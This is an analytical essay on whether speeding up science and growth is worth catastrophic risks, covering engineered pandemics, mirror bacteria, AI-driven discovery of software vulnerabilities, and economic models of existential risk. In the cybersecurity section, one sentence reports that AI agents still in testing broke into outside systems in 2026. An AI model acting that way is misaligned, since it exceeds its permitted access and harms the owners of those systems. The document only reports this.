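Even without gain-of-function research, general progress in biology might eventually let small groups design deadly viruses. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), Matt Clancy, an economist then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked whether speeding up science as a whole would still be good given this risk. He compared the world as it is with one that pauses science for a year. With the pause, people lose some income and health, but a dangerous period in biology also begins a year later.

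He illustrated the trade with a family. A child is born just as the danger begins, and from then on everyone has an extra chance *d* of dying each year in an engineered pandemic. Each life has the same total value, U. Another year of science exposes the child to the danger for one more year, which threatens the child's life and the grandchild's, at a cost of 2dU. Since discoveries take decades to spread, only the grandchild benefits from them. If science improves that life by a share *x* through income and a share *y* through health, it breaks even when

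2dU = (x + y)U, or d = (x + y)/2.

Clancy estimated that a year of science raises income by 0.25% in every later year. He valued a year of healthy life at 2 units and measured the benefit of income by its logarithm, so the extra income adds about 0.125% to the value of a life. World life expectancy has been rising by about 0.34 years annually, and he credited science with 56% of that, a gain of roughly 0.26%. Half the sum of these two gains is about 0.2%. By this estimate, science is worth the danger if it adds less than about 0.2% to everyone's yearly chance of dying.

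The full model covers the whole world population and has more realistic timing. The dangerous period begins after 15 years, whereas the benefits of today's science take 74 years to reach the average person: 20 to become technology and 54 to spread worldwide. There is also a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much, for instance through advanced AI or nuclear war, that past trends no longer apply. This works like a discount rate, giving less weight to the distant future. The break-even figure hardly changes. It is 0.15% with a simple treatment of health and 0.13% with a more realistic one.

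To estimate the danger, Clancy used the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists made forecasts, debated them and then revised them. The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100, and the median biosecurity specialist gave about 10%. Clancy converted such forecasts into yearly risks of death by assuming, for example, that pandemics killing 1% to 10% of people would kill 2% on average. The results below compare the value of spending a dollar on science with the value of giving it to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

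| | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Added risk of death per year | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Value of science, simple health model | 326 times | 239 times |
| Value of science, realistic health model | 68 times | 48 times |
| Risk of extinction per year | 0.00016% | 0.023% |
| Future needed to make science a bad bet | 19,000 to 91,000 years | 95 to 472 years |

Judged on deaths alone, the benefits of science far outweigh the risks. The specialists' forecast amounts to an extra pandemic as deadly as Covid-19 was in 2021 every two and a half years, but this is less than a third of the break-even risk. If the danger began next year instead of in 15 years, the value of science under the specialists' forecast would fall by only about 5% in the simple model.

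Extinction changes the answer because it also destroys everything that would have come later. To account for this, Clancy subtracted a further loss, almost exactly equal to the yearly risk of extinction multiplied by the value of the future beyond the present era, measured in years of the world's current welfare. In the realistic model, the benefits of a year of science equal about eight days of present welfare on the specialists' forecasts and eleven on the superforecasters'. On the specialists' forecasts, the extinction risk outweighs those benefits if the future is worth more than 95 years of present welfare, and most people would accept that it is. On the superforecasters' forecasts, the future would have to be worth more than about 19,000 years.

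Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. People who were better at predicting others' answers gave lower risks of extinction. Those most worried about AI also gave much higher odds of natural disasters such as asteroid impacts, which suggests general pessimism, and he suspects that pessimists are drawn to studying catastrophe. These are reasonable grounds for doubting the higher estimates, but they are weak evidence about a risk that nobody has observed. People who predict others' views well may still be wrong about the risk itself, and only 14 biosecurity specialists took part.

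He thinks there is a 75% chance that the superforecasters are right. Even if they are wrong, he sees a 50% chance that the necessary discoveries already exist, in which case slowing science would no longer help. He also sees a 50% chance that faster science would bring defences sooner and shorten the dangerous period. That leaves about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the risk of extinction, and he concludes that governments should speed up science and reduce its dangers as separate goals.

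A 6% chance can still determine the net effect if the loss is large enough. Clancy acknowledges this but declines to do the calculation. Six per cent of the specialists' estimate of extinction risk is about 0.0014% a year. That risk alone would outweigh the benefits for anyone who values the future at more than about 2,000 years of present welfare. The equally likely case in which faster science lowers the risk would offset some or all of this loss, depending on how much sooner the defences arrived.

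The forecasts show risk rising and then falling. After removing the effects of transformative AI and other upheavals, Clancy found that the specialists' estimate of the yearly risk of a major engineered pandemic was 0.18% before 2030, 0.41% between 2030 and 2050, and 0.13% after that. The superforecasters' figures were 0.04%, 0.06% and 0.05%, so their later risk is still above the present one. Clancy treats these changes as weak evidence because they are small compared with the disagreement among forecasters. They fit his observation that research responds to danger. For example, about 5% of new scientific papers after May 2020 were about Covid-19.

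Clancy's results provide little support for gain-of-function research itself, because he compares the benefits of all science, from cancer drugs to better batteries, with the dangers of one branch of it. A government that stops funding a few experiments keeps nearly all those benefits, and Clancy himself exempts gain-of-function research from his advice to set the risks aside.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Chemists already make simple mirror molecules, which could become long-lasting drugs because the body's enzymes are slow to break them down. Some scientists hoped to build a whole mirror cell, partly to learn how life works.

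A mirror bacterium would be built from mirror images of the molecules found in ordinary bacteria. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal Science that nobody should make one unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. They included the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala and others who had worked towards making one. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might barely respond to a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check would probably not attack it either. It could then spread through soil and water and infect people, animals and crops, with no obvious way to remove it. The scientists thought that building one was at least a decade away.

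Nobody can test this fear without making a mirror bacterium. It might struggle to feed itself because most nutrients have the wrong handedness, but the scientists judged that it could find enough usable ones. The case for stopping holds even if the danger is unlikely, because little would be lost. Chemists can make mirror drugs without living mirror cells, and the research wouldn't protect anyone from a natural threat. Influenza will cause more pandemics whether or not virologists study it, but no mirror germs are known to exist.

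In February 2025, many participants at the fiftieth-anniversary conference at Asilomar backed the call not to create mirror life, and UNESCO's bioethics committee later recommended a precautionary moratorium. Participants at further conferences in Paris and Manchester discussed how much related research to restrict. Ting Zhu, a biologist in China who makes mirror molecules, has objected that a mirror cell is very far off and that broad limits would block useful work.

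The US policy of July 2026 counts the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so federal money can't pay for it. The policy doesn't specify which steps towards a mirror cell the ban covers, and a private laboratory could still carry out all of them.

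## Finding flaws in software

Searching software for flaws is easier to justify than altering a virus, because the flaws already exist, while an altered virus may be a new danger. But attackers can also use the results. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something its owners didn't intend, such as reading private files or taking over the machine. Someone who finds one can report it so that the developers can publish a patch (a corrected version of the program), or keep it secret and use it to break in. Both uses start with the same search, so a tool that makes searching easier helps both defenders and attackers.

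Most computer break-ins are ordinary crimes. This section counts a cyberattack as a catastrophe only if it cuts off power, water or medical care for more than 100 million people, which has never happened. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a scheme to protect organisations, including some that supply these services. Anthropic estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect that many people, though "affect" may mean something much milder than a blackout.

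### Offensive-then-defensive scaling

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders both put more effort into a conflict. One of its cases is the search for zero-days, vulnerabilities that the software's developers and users don't know about. An attacker gains a zero-day by finding a flaw that the defenders have missed.

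Suppose a program has N flaws, and that attackers make enough effort to find A of them and defenders enough to find D. If the two sides search independently, the expected number of zero-days is

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

The first part of the formula is the number of flaws the attackers find, and the rest is the share the defenders have missed. The minimums cap the number each side can find at the total number of flaws. If both sides find the same share p, the formula becomes N × p × (1 − p). The middle column below shows the result for a program with 100 flaws.

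| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws only attackers know | Flaws attackers can use on a device that never gets updates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 19 |
| 50% | 25 | 75 |
| 90% | 9 | 99 |
| 99% | 1 | 100 |

When attackers and defenders each find few flaws, they seldom find the same ones. The computer scientist Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that defenders therefore gain little by searching, and the model supports his argument at low levels of effort. If each side finds 10% of 100 flaws, attackers have 9 zero-days. Attackers who double their effort raise that number to 18, while defenders who double theirs lower it only to 8. If each side finds 90%, defenders gain more from further searching. They would eliminate all 9 zero-days by finding the remaining flaws, while attackers who did the same would gain only one more.

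Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, because growing investment by both sides favours attackers at first and defenders later. They found it in ground invasions too. A small defending army leaves gaps along a border where an invader can concentrate its forces, but a large enough army can cover the whole border.

The pattern holds only if defenders can eventually cover everything. Missile defence probably doesn't meet this condition. If defenders fire one interceptor at each missile and each interceptor works 80% of the time, then on average 2 of 10 missiles get through, and 20 of 100. More investment on both sides keeps helping the attacker, unless the defender can somehow deploy enough interceptors to cover the whole sky.

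Even for software, a few zero-days can be enough to cause a disaster. When both sides find 99% of the flaws, attackers hold one zero-day on average and have about a 63% chance of holding at least one. If a single zero-day is enough, the average makes the later stages look safer than they are. Many attacks need several flaws in a row, however, which helps defenders.

The number of attackers matters most at the start, when everyone finds only a small share of the flaws. If everyone finds 10%, going from one attacker to five independent ones raises the number of flaws that at least one attacker holds from 9 to 37. If everyone finds 90%, that number rises only from 9 to 10.

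### Patches, new code and overlapping searches

In the model, a flaw is harmless once a defender has found it. In practice, someone has to write a patch, and every user has to install it. Once the patch is published, attackers can locate the flaw by comparing the old version with the new one. Suppose defenders find 90% of the flaws and publish patches for all of them, but a hospital has installed only half of the patches. Attackers can then use 54 flaws against the hospital, rather than the 9 the model predicts.

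Some devices, such as old industrial controllers and cheap internet-connected cameras, never get updates. The number of usable flaws in them only rises, as the last column of the table shows. Every flaw that either side discovers adds to the danger, so the risk stays raised until someone replaces or disconnects the device.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that nobody adds new flaws during the search. But developers constantly write new code, so defenders get the long-run advantage only if they find flaws faster than developers create them. Scanning code before release would help a great deal, because flaws fixed at that stage need no patch later. A stronger search tool can have the opposite effect by exposing kinds of flaws that nobody could find before. In the model, that means N was larger than anyone thought and p was smaller.

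Assuming that attackers and defenders search independently is probably too pessimistic. If both use the same tool, they will tend to find the same flaws, and if their searches were identical, attackers would never hold a zero-day. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider the short-run effect of automated searching uncertain, because greater overlap could offset the attackers' early advantage. But a careful attacker can look where defenders have not.

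### SATAN and fuzzing

People have argued about such tools before. In April 1995 the programmers Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that checked the computers on a network for well-known weaknesses. Critics warned that it would let unskilled intruders break into systems everywhere. Farmer and Venema replied that intruders already had similar tools and that administrators needed one. The predicted wave of attacks didn't come, and administrators began routinely scanning their own networks.

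That outcome is only mildly reassuring about later tools, because SATAN mostly looked for weaknesses that already had known fixes. An administrator could often act on its results the same day, but when a tool finds new flaws, users have to wait for a patch.

Fuzzing finds new flaws by feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and watching for crashes. Barton Miller and his students at the University of Wisconsin showed around 1990 that random input could crash at least a quarter of the standard Unix programs they tried. Since 2016, Google has offered free fuzzing to important open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and reuse), which has exposed more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

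Even so, fuzzing has reached only part of the world's software, because someone usually has to write a small program that feeds suitable inputs to each piece of code, and volunteers who maintain open-source software seldom have time. Fuzzers also work poorly on programs that require a long exchange of messages in the right order, and they miss mistakes that don't cause a crash or another visible fault. A test can also run a flawed line of code without exposing the flaw. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 16-year-old vulnerability in the video software FFmpeg, in a line that automated tests had run five million times. Fuzzing raised the share of flaws that defenders find, but for most software that share remained far below the level at which defenders have the advantage in the model.

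### Early access for defenders

Language models can read code and reason about it, which removes much of the preparation that fuzzing requires. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It didn't release the model to the public. Its Project Glasswing gave access and up to $100 million in free use to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, to the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. In June it began adding about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

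OpenAI launched a similar programme, Daybreak, in May. It offers ordinary models for checking code and gives more permissive ones to users whose defensive work it has verified, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches Daybreak for AI-Powered Vulnerability Detection and Patch Validation* (2026). A related project, Patch the Planet, pays security researchers to work with open-source maintainers. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page now advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders.

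Early access for defenders could remove the peak in zero-days, if their lead lasts and they fix the flaws they find. Suppose that in the simple model, defenders stay one row ahead of attackers in the table, finding 50% of the flaws while attackers still find 10%, then 90% against 50%, and then 99% against 90%. The number of zero-days drops from 9 to 5, stays at 5, and then falls below 1, without ever reaching the peak of 25.

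Defenders' lead over attackers may be short. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. The security specialist Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. If he is right, attackers may have had comparable tools from the start.

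Verification is also imperfect. Fernholz, in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, describes an engineer with a hobbyist's interest in security who joined Daybreak by uploading a photo of his driver's licence. In two hours, he used one of its models to find a severe flaw in software that the Ubuntu operating system uses. He reported it and the maintainers fixed it. Defenders also complain that access limits hold them back while criminals can strip the safeguards from freely downloadable models.

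### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic publishes running totals for its work on open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the figures for 22 May, and *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* (Cimpanu, 2026) reported the number of candidates at about the same time. Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for 2 November.

| | Late May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
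|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | over 23,000 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. Maintainers fixed an average of just over three flaws a day, while Anthropic reported about 21. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if no more reports arrived.

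The backlog overstates the number of real dangers. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an independent check, so some are false alarms. Outside security firms had confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic's definition of a confirmed flaw includes bugs that somebody had already reported or that maintainers don't consider worth fixing.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, counted fewer fixes in Anthropic's public ledger than the 629 Anthropic reported. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), he found 5,276 valid, distinct flaws among the ledger's 7,349 entries, plus 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn reports. The ledger marked only 217 as fixed, about 4% of the valid ones. That was 15 more than in September, although Anthropic had added 4,613 entries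 since then. The two counts may differ because each source records fixes differently, but on either count most of the reported flaws remain open.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, he judged that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low in severity. Curl is only one project, and specialists have examined it unusually closely. Still, his experience shows why maintainers' time is now scarcer than flaws to fix. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow its reports so that they can write patches.

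These figures weaken the case that a head start alone will prevent a peak. Suppose defenders have found 50 of a program's 100 flaws but fixed only six of them (12%). If attackers then find 50 as well, they can expect to hold 47 usable flaws, not the 25 in the table. This calculation treats all flaws as equally serious, but maintainers usually fix the worst first.

Companies with paid engineers have moved faster. By mid-November 2026, Microsoft had issued more than 5,100 security fixes that year, compared with an average of around 100 a month in 2025, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Oracle switched from quarterly to monthly patches. OpenAI claimed in June that its scanner had examined 30,000 codebases and that more than 500,000 of its findings had been fixed (Help Net Security, *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them*, 2026). That total isn't comparable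 with Anthropic's, because a program judged the fixes and OpenAI didn't say how serious the findings were.

OpenAI's most recent large search covered the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. In October its agents found 948 distinct ways for an ordinary user to gain full control of a machine, at a cost of about $1.2 million. They also drafted a patch for each. Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reports that after ten days the kernel contained fixes for 61 of them and another 43 were in preparation. An attacker can use these flaws only after gaining some access to the machine.

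Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote in November that "fixes are now coming in faster than the new reports", which he said "sounds lovely if true" (ITPro, *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*). If the trend continues, the kernel's backlog will shrink. Anthropic's figures don't yet show a shrinking backlog for open-source software in general.

### How quickly attacks follow

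A patch helps only those who install it before an attack, and the time to do so seems to be shrinking. The security researcher Himanshu Anand wrote in May that AI could turn a patch into a working attack in 30 minutes. He concluded that the usual 90-day period for keeping a reported flaw secret no longer protected anyone. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) says that in November Google and its subsidiary Mandiant reported at least one criminal or state operation that turns new patches into attacks without human involvement.

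The same month, attackers began using a flaw in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely, within about a week of its disclosure. The US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal offices three days to patch it. A suspected Chinese espionage group exploited another flaw, in VMware's vCenter, which manages servers, for more than two months before a fix existed.

These examples show what attackers can do, but not how long an attack takes on average or who benefits from a shorter secrecy period. Anand argued that since ten researchers had found the same flaw within six weeks, an attacker could find it too, so secrecy mainly delays users' protection. But if nobody else has found a flaw, publishing it early alerts attackers to it. For two critical flaws in PHP, a language that many websites run on, OpenAI and others spent two months preparing protections before disclosure (OpenAI's *Patch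 the Planet*). Two teams had found both flaws independently.

So far, attackers have used only a tiny proportion of the flaws that defenders have published. The public catalogue of vulnerabilities gained roughly 95,000 entries from January to mid-November 2026, about twice as many as in all of 2025. Hackaday notes that only around 200 of these were on CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. CISA added about 240 flaws to that list in 2025, including some older ones, so there is no surge in its figures.

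Google's figures suggest otherwise. ITPro reports that monthly disclosures more than doubled between January and October and that the number of exploited flaws rose similarly. CISA lists a flaw only if it has reliable evidence of an attack and a remedy to recommend, so its list can miss many exploited flaws, especially those used in recent or well-hidden attacks. Both sources also count flaws without measuring the damage they cause, though one flaw in a system that runs power stations could matter more than a thousand in office software.

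### The long-run forecast and the case against it

Some security researchers expect 2026 and 2027 to be difficult, but think defenders will gain the advantage afterwards. They argue that AI can, for the first time, thoroughly search nearly all important code for flaws. Users are most exposed now because the tools are uncovering decades of mistakes in programs that millions of people already run. Once developers have fixed these and scan new code before release, attackers should find much less to exploit. Anthropic hopes for a "permanent advantage for defenders".

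This forecast depends on the supply of serious flaws running low. If the first thorough search finds three-quarters of them, later searches should find fewer, even with much better models. The results so far don't show this decline. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that an older Anthropic model found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks early in 2026. Mythos then found 271, and in November OpenAI reported 81 more, all of high severity.

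OpenAI's October search of the Linux kernel found about five times as many ways to gain full control as its July search had, despite the patches in between (Root.cz's *OpenAI našlo 948 lokálních eskalací práv v linuxovém jádře*). The searches probably differed in effort as well as model, so the comparison can't show how many flaws remain, but it does suggest that the July search missed many.

Even if zero-days eventually become scarce, intruders could still steal passwords, trick employees, or exploit badly configured networks. They then have to work through the victim's systems until they reach something valuable. That used to take many hours of skilled labour, which protected small firms and ordinary people because they weren't worth the effort. AI agents weaken this protection by reducing the skilled labour needed. Google and Mandiant have seen attackers let agents carry out whole stages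 of live intrusions, and in 2026 agents that AI companies were only testing also broke into outside systems.

Offensive-then-defensive scaling may not apply to deception. Defenders can permanently remove a flaw from a program, but an employee who ignores one fraudulent message may fall for the next. As with missiles, if defences still stop 99% of attempts when attackers make ten times as many, ten times as many will succeed.

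Defenders can automate this work too. An AI system can watch a network continuously, and Anthropic says Mythos helped a bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. Hardware keys that replace passwords make some kinds of deception almost useless. No one has established a limit on how good such defences can become, so the comparison with missiles may be too pessimistic. But the forecast that defenders will gain an advantage is much better supported for flaws in code than for intrusion as a whole, so the chance of a catastrophic attack may not peak in 2027 even if the number of zero-days does.

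### What would show that the peak has passed

The most direct sign of whether defenders have passed the peak is the overlap between their discoveries and attackers' discoveries. If the two sides search independently, the share of one side's discoveries that the other already has is an estimate of p. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports that people were already publicly discussing about a third of the kernel flaws in OpenAI's October search. In the simple model the peak comes at one half, so a p of one third would mean that the number of zero-days was still rising. The true share may be lower, because similar tools tend to find the same flaws, which inflates the overlap. An overlap of 90% or more between quite different tools would be good evidence that defenders had passed the peak.

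A second test would be to run successively stronger models on the same code every few months, with the same budget. If each run found fewer new serious flaws, the code would be running out of them. Counts from separate company announcements can't show this, because the companies choose different programs, budgets and definitions of a serious flaw.

Fixes would also have to outpace reports across open-source software, not only in Linux. It matters even more whether most machines install a patch before attackers can exploit the flaw it fixes. Anthropic's count of patches doesn't show this, because it records when a maintainer publishes a fix, not when users install it.

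Finally, the number of exploited flaws and the harm from attacks would have to fall for several years while searching continued to get cheaper. The figures would also need to cover old equipment, such as the generation of firewalls that the manufacturer SonicWall told customers in November to replace immediately. Attackers who find less to exploit in well-maintained software can turn to old devices that people still use.

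## Economic growth as a whole

The cases so far each concern one technology, which a government could promote or hold back separately. Some economists make the same claim about growth in general, arguing that a growing economy first creates new dangers and later becomes rich enough to pay for removing them. In this section, "catastrophe" means an existential catastrophe. None has happened, so nobody can measure how the likelihood of one changes with income. Pollution is the nearest substitute with data.

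### Pollution and income

In 1955 the economist Simon Kuznets suggested that inequality rises and then falls as a country develops. The environmental Kuznets curve is the same idea applied to pollution, which gets worse in the early stages of growth and improves once people are rich enough.

*The environmental Kuznets curve after 25 years* (Stern 2015) traces the idea of the curve to a 1991 dispute over free trade between the United States, Canada and Mexico. Opponents said growth would ruin Mexico's environment. Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger compared air measurements from cities around the world with national incomes. Sulphur dioxide and dark smoke were worst at incomes of about $4,000 to $5,000 a head, roughly Mexico's level at the time, so further growth seemed likely to clean the air. *Economic Growth and the Environment* (Grossman and Krueger 1994) added measurements of oxygen, sewage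 bacteria and heavy metals in rivers. Most indicators got worse and then better as income rose, usually turning before it reached $8,000 a head.

The World Bank popularised the curve in 1992, but the research behind its report had mixed results. As incomes rose, access to clean water and sanitation improved steadily, but river quality worsened, and household waste and carbon dioxide emissions per person kept rising. Local air pollution peaked at incomes of $3,000 to $4,000, and deforestation showed no relation to income.

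Later estimates of the turning point vary enormously. (The dollars in this table come from different years, so small differences mean nothing.)

| What researchers measured | Income per head at the peak |
|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide in city air | $4,000 to $5,000 |
| Sulphur dioxide emissions, 1994 estimate | about $10,400 |
| Sulphur dioxide emissions, rich countries only | $9,000 |
| Sulphur dioxide emissions, rich and poor countries | over $100,000 |
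| Carbon dioxide emissions, one 2014 estimate | $378,000 |

A peak at $378,000 is far above any country's average income, so in practice carbon dioxide emissions simply rise with income.

City air can improve while a country's total emissions are still growing, because factories and people spread out from the centres. This is why the first row is lower than the others. The third and fourth rows differ because early studies relied mostly on rich countries, and adding poorer ones pushed the estimated peak out of reach. Harbaugh, Levinson and Wilson reanalysed an updated version of Grossman and Krueger's data and found little support for a rise and fall in several important air pollutants. The results changed with small, reasonable changes to the method.

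A more basic statistical problem is that income and pollution both drift over time, and two drifting series often appear related when they aren't. Stern cites an experiment in which Verbeke and De Clercq generated large numbers of unrelated artificial series, tested them for the curve, and found it in 40% of cases.

Pollution did rise and then fall in some places. *The Green Solow Model* plots American emissions of the main air pollutants over several decades, and most rose and then fell while income grew by about 2% a year. The dispute is over whether growth caused the fall.

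### Sulphur dioxide and carbon dioxide

To separate the effect of growth from everything else that changes over time, Stern compared how fast emissions and incomes grew in different countries over several decades up to 2010. For both sulphur dioxide and carbon dioxide, 1% more income went with roughly 0.9% more emissions, and neither showed a turning point within the range of real incomes. But in a country with average characteristics and no growth, sulphur emissions would have fallen by at least 1% a year, while carbon dioxide emissions would not have changed much.

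On these figures, sulphur emissions would fall slowly in a rich country growing at 1% a year and rise by about 3% a year in a middle-income country growing at 5%. In Stern's analysis, growth raises emissions at every income level. The pattern resembles an environmental Kuznets curve because rich countries tend to grow more slowly. Regulation and cleaner technology reduce emissions, and poor countries often adopt these soon after rich ones. Moving dirty industries abroad seems to have contributed little to the reductions.

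Sulphur dioxide is also an easier problem than carbon dioxide. It damages lungs, crops and buildings fairly close to its source, so the country that pays to remove it gets much of the benefit. Power stations can burn low-sulphur coal or strip the gas from their smoke at a moderate cost. Carbon dioxide spreads around the world and stays in the air for centuries, and for a long time the only way to emit much less of it was to burn less fuel. China has cut its sulphur emissions by more than half since 2010, while its carbon emissions have continued to grow.

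Existential risk resembles carbon dioxide more than sulphur dioxide in this respect, because a country that makes the world safer bears the whole burden but shares the benefit with everyone. Kenneth Arrow and colleagues objected to the curve in 1995 because "grow now, clean up later" assumes the damage along the way never gets bad enough to stop growth. That assumption is usually fair for air pollution. The objection is much more serious for existential risk, because whether growth will lead to extinction is the question in dispute.

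### Passing through dangerous technology faster

Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with a model that contains no economics. The hazard rate depends only on the overall level of technology, A, which takes in dangerous inventions and protective ones alike. One can then add up the risk by level of technology instead of by year:

H = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA,

where δ(A) is the yearly hazard at level A and Ȧ is the speed at which the world moves through that level. Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each level and therefore halves the risk. A stretch of technology with a hazard of 0.2% a year adds 0.1 to the cumulative hazard if the world takes fifty years to get through it, and 0.05 if it takes twenty-five.

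In this model, faster progress lowers the cumulative hazard over all future time if that total is finite. People living through such an acceleration could still see the hazard climb faster than before and conclude that the acceleration was a mistake. If the total is infinite, catastrophe is certain with or without a temporary acceleration, though a permanent one might make the total finite.

Permanent stagnation is the worst choice in the long run, because a hazard that never falls eventually makes catastrophe certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard may have been much lower then than it is today, but humanity would have to live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again, and if this were repeated enough times, one of them would presumably end in disaster.

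Even if the model is correct, its result has limits. It applies only if every technology speeds up equally, so it doesn't cover a policy that speeds up vaccines but not virus engineering. The lead must also last. If the world later falls back to its old path, it has only exchanged some years at one level of hazard for the same number at another. Finally, the model gives no reason to expect that the hazard will ever fall, so the two economists turn to wealth to explain why it might.

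### Why a richer society might buy safety

In their second model, new technology always makes the world more dangerous unless someone acts. A planner decides what share x of potential output people consume and gives up the rest for safety, either by banning risky kinds of production or by paying for protection such as pandemic detection. The hazard is proportional to A^α × x^β, where A is the level of technology. In the published calibration α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling technology doubles the hazard if x stays the same, and halving x cuts it to a quarter. A society that doubles its technology and spends the entire gain on safety has half the hazard and the same consumption as before.

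At first the planner spends nothing on safety, because people are poor enough to want the extra consumption badly and the future they would be protecting is worth less than it will be later. Meanwhile, the hazard rises along with technology. Eventually safety becomes worth buying, and from then on the planner gives up an ever larger share of output for it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the resulting rise and fall in the hazard an existential risk Kuznets curve. They admit it is odd for a society to spend nothing on safety until the hazard peaks, but say a small change to the model removes this feature without affecting the long run.

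Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists call the curvature of utility and write as γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. If γ is 1.5, each doubling adds about 71% as much as the one before, so welfare approaches a ceiling as consumption grows.

Once the planner is buying safety, the best policy balances two quantities. Giving up 1% of consumption costs an amount of welfare proportional to C^(1−γ), where C is consumption. Its benefit is proportional to the hazard multiplied by V, the value of civilisation's future. Setting the two equal gives

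δ = C^(1−γ) / (βV).

| Curvature | Welfare from 1% more consumption, as people get richer | Value of the future | Hazard in the long run | Chance of surviving indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Grows | Grows equally fast | Settles at a constant level | Zero |
| Exactly 1 | Stays the same | Grows in proportion to time | Falls in proportion to 1/time | Zero |
| Above 1 | Shrinks towards nothing | Approaches a ceiling | Falls exponentially | Above zero |

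With curvature above 1, a very rich society would gain almost nothing from more consumption and could lose everything, so it keeps tightening its rules. With curvature of exactly 1, the hazard keeps falling, but too slowly to stop the total risk from growing without limit. When a hazard falls in proportion to 1/time, the years from 1,000 to 10,000 add as much risk as the years from 100 to 1,000. With curvature below 1, the planner always finds the next increase in consumption worth some risk. Faster growth can then shorten the time humanity can expect to survive, because humanity sooner reaches the level of risk that the planner accepts.

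Stern describes a similar condition for pollution, from Pasten and Figueroa. The condition depends on how curvature compares with how easily producers can replace polluting methods. At the intermediate level of ease where the two effects balance, pollution falls with growth if curvature is above 1 and rises if it is below 1.

So the whole argument depends on the curvature of the utility function, which must stay above 1 even at incomes many times higher than today's. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5 as a central estimate from macroeconomics. Clancy's study of the returns to science measures the value of income by its logarithm, another common choice, which sets the curvature at exactly 1. Economists estimate curvature from how people behave at incomes that exist today, and nobody has been able to observe it at the much higher incomes in the model.

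Even with the right curvature, growth must not slow too much. If technology came to grow as a power of time instead of exponentially, survival would be possible in the calibrated model only if that power were greater than five. Growth by the same absolute amount each year, which is a power of one, would not be enough.

### What the calibration implies

The 2024 version of the model starts in 1949, with technology growing by 2% a year and a planner who discounts future welfare by 2% a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set today's hazard at roughly 0.1% a year to match a figure that the climate economist Nicholas Stern assumed in 2007. The chance of surviving indefinitely from today is then about 65%. A sudden jump in technology equal to ten years of normal growth raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points.

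With these settings, the hazard peaks at about 0.18% a year around 2050 and returns to today's level only around 2150. In the long run it halves about every 170 years. A "time of perils" like this lasts for centuries, and most of the danger comes more than a hundred years from now. The table compares normal growth with the ten-year leap and with a permanent freeze at today's technology. The 65% figure and the leap's effect on it are published results, and the other figures are approximate calculations from the same settings.

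| Chance of surviving | 30 years | 100 years | 500 years | Indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal growth | 96% | 86% | 68% | 65% |
| Ten-year leap now | 95% | 86% | 69% | 66% |
| Permanent freeze | 97% | 90% | 58% | 0% |

A freeze gives the best odds for almost three centuries, and after that growth is better. The leap makes the next thirty years slightly more dangerous, because it brings the peak in risk closer, but it makes almost no difference over a century. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down. In the model, people who care about the distant future should want to hurry, while someone who cares only about living children and grandchildren might prefer to wait. This reverses the usual association of caution with concern for the distant future.

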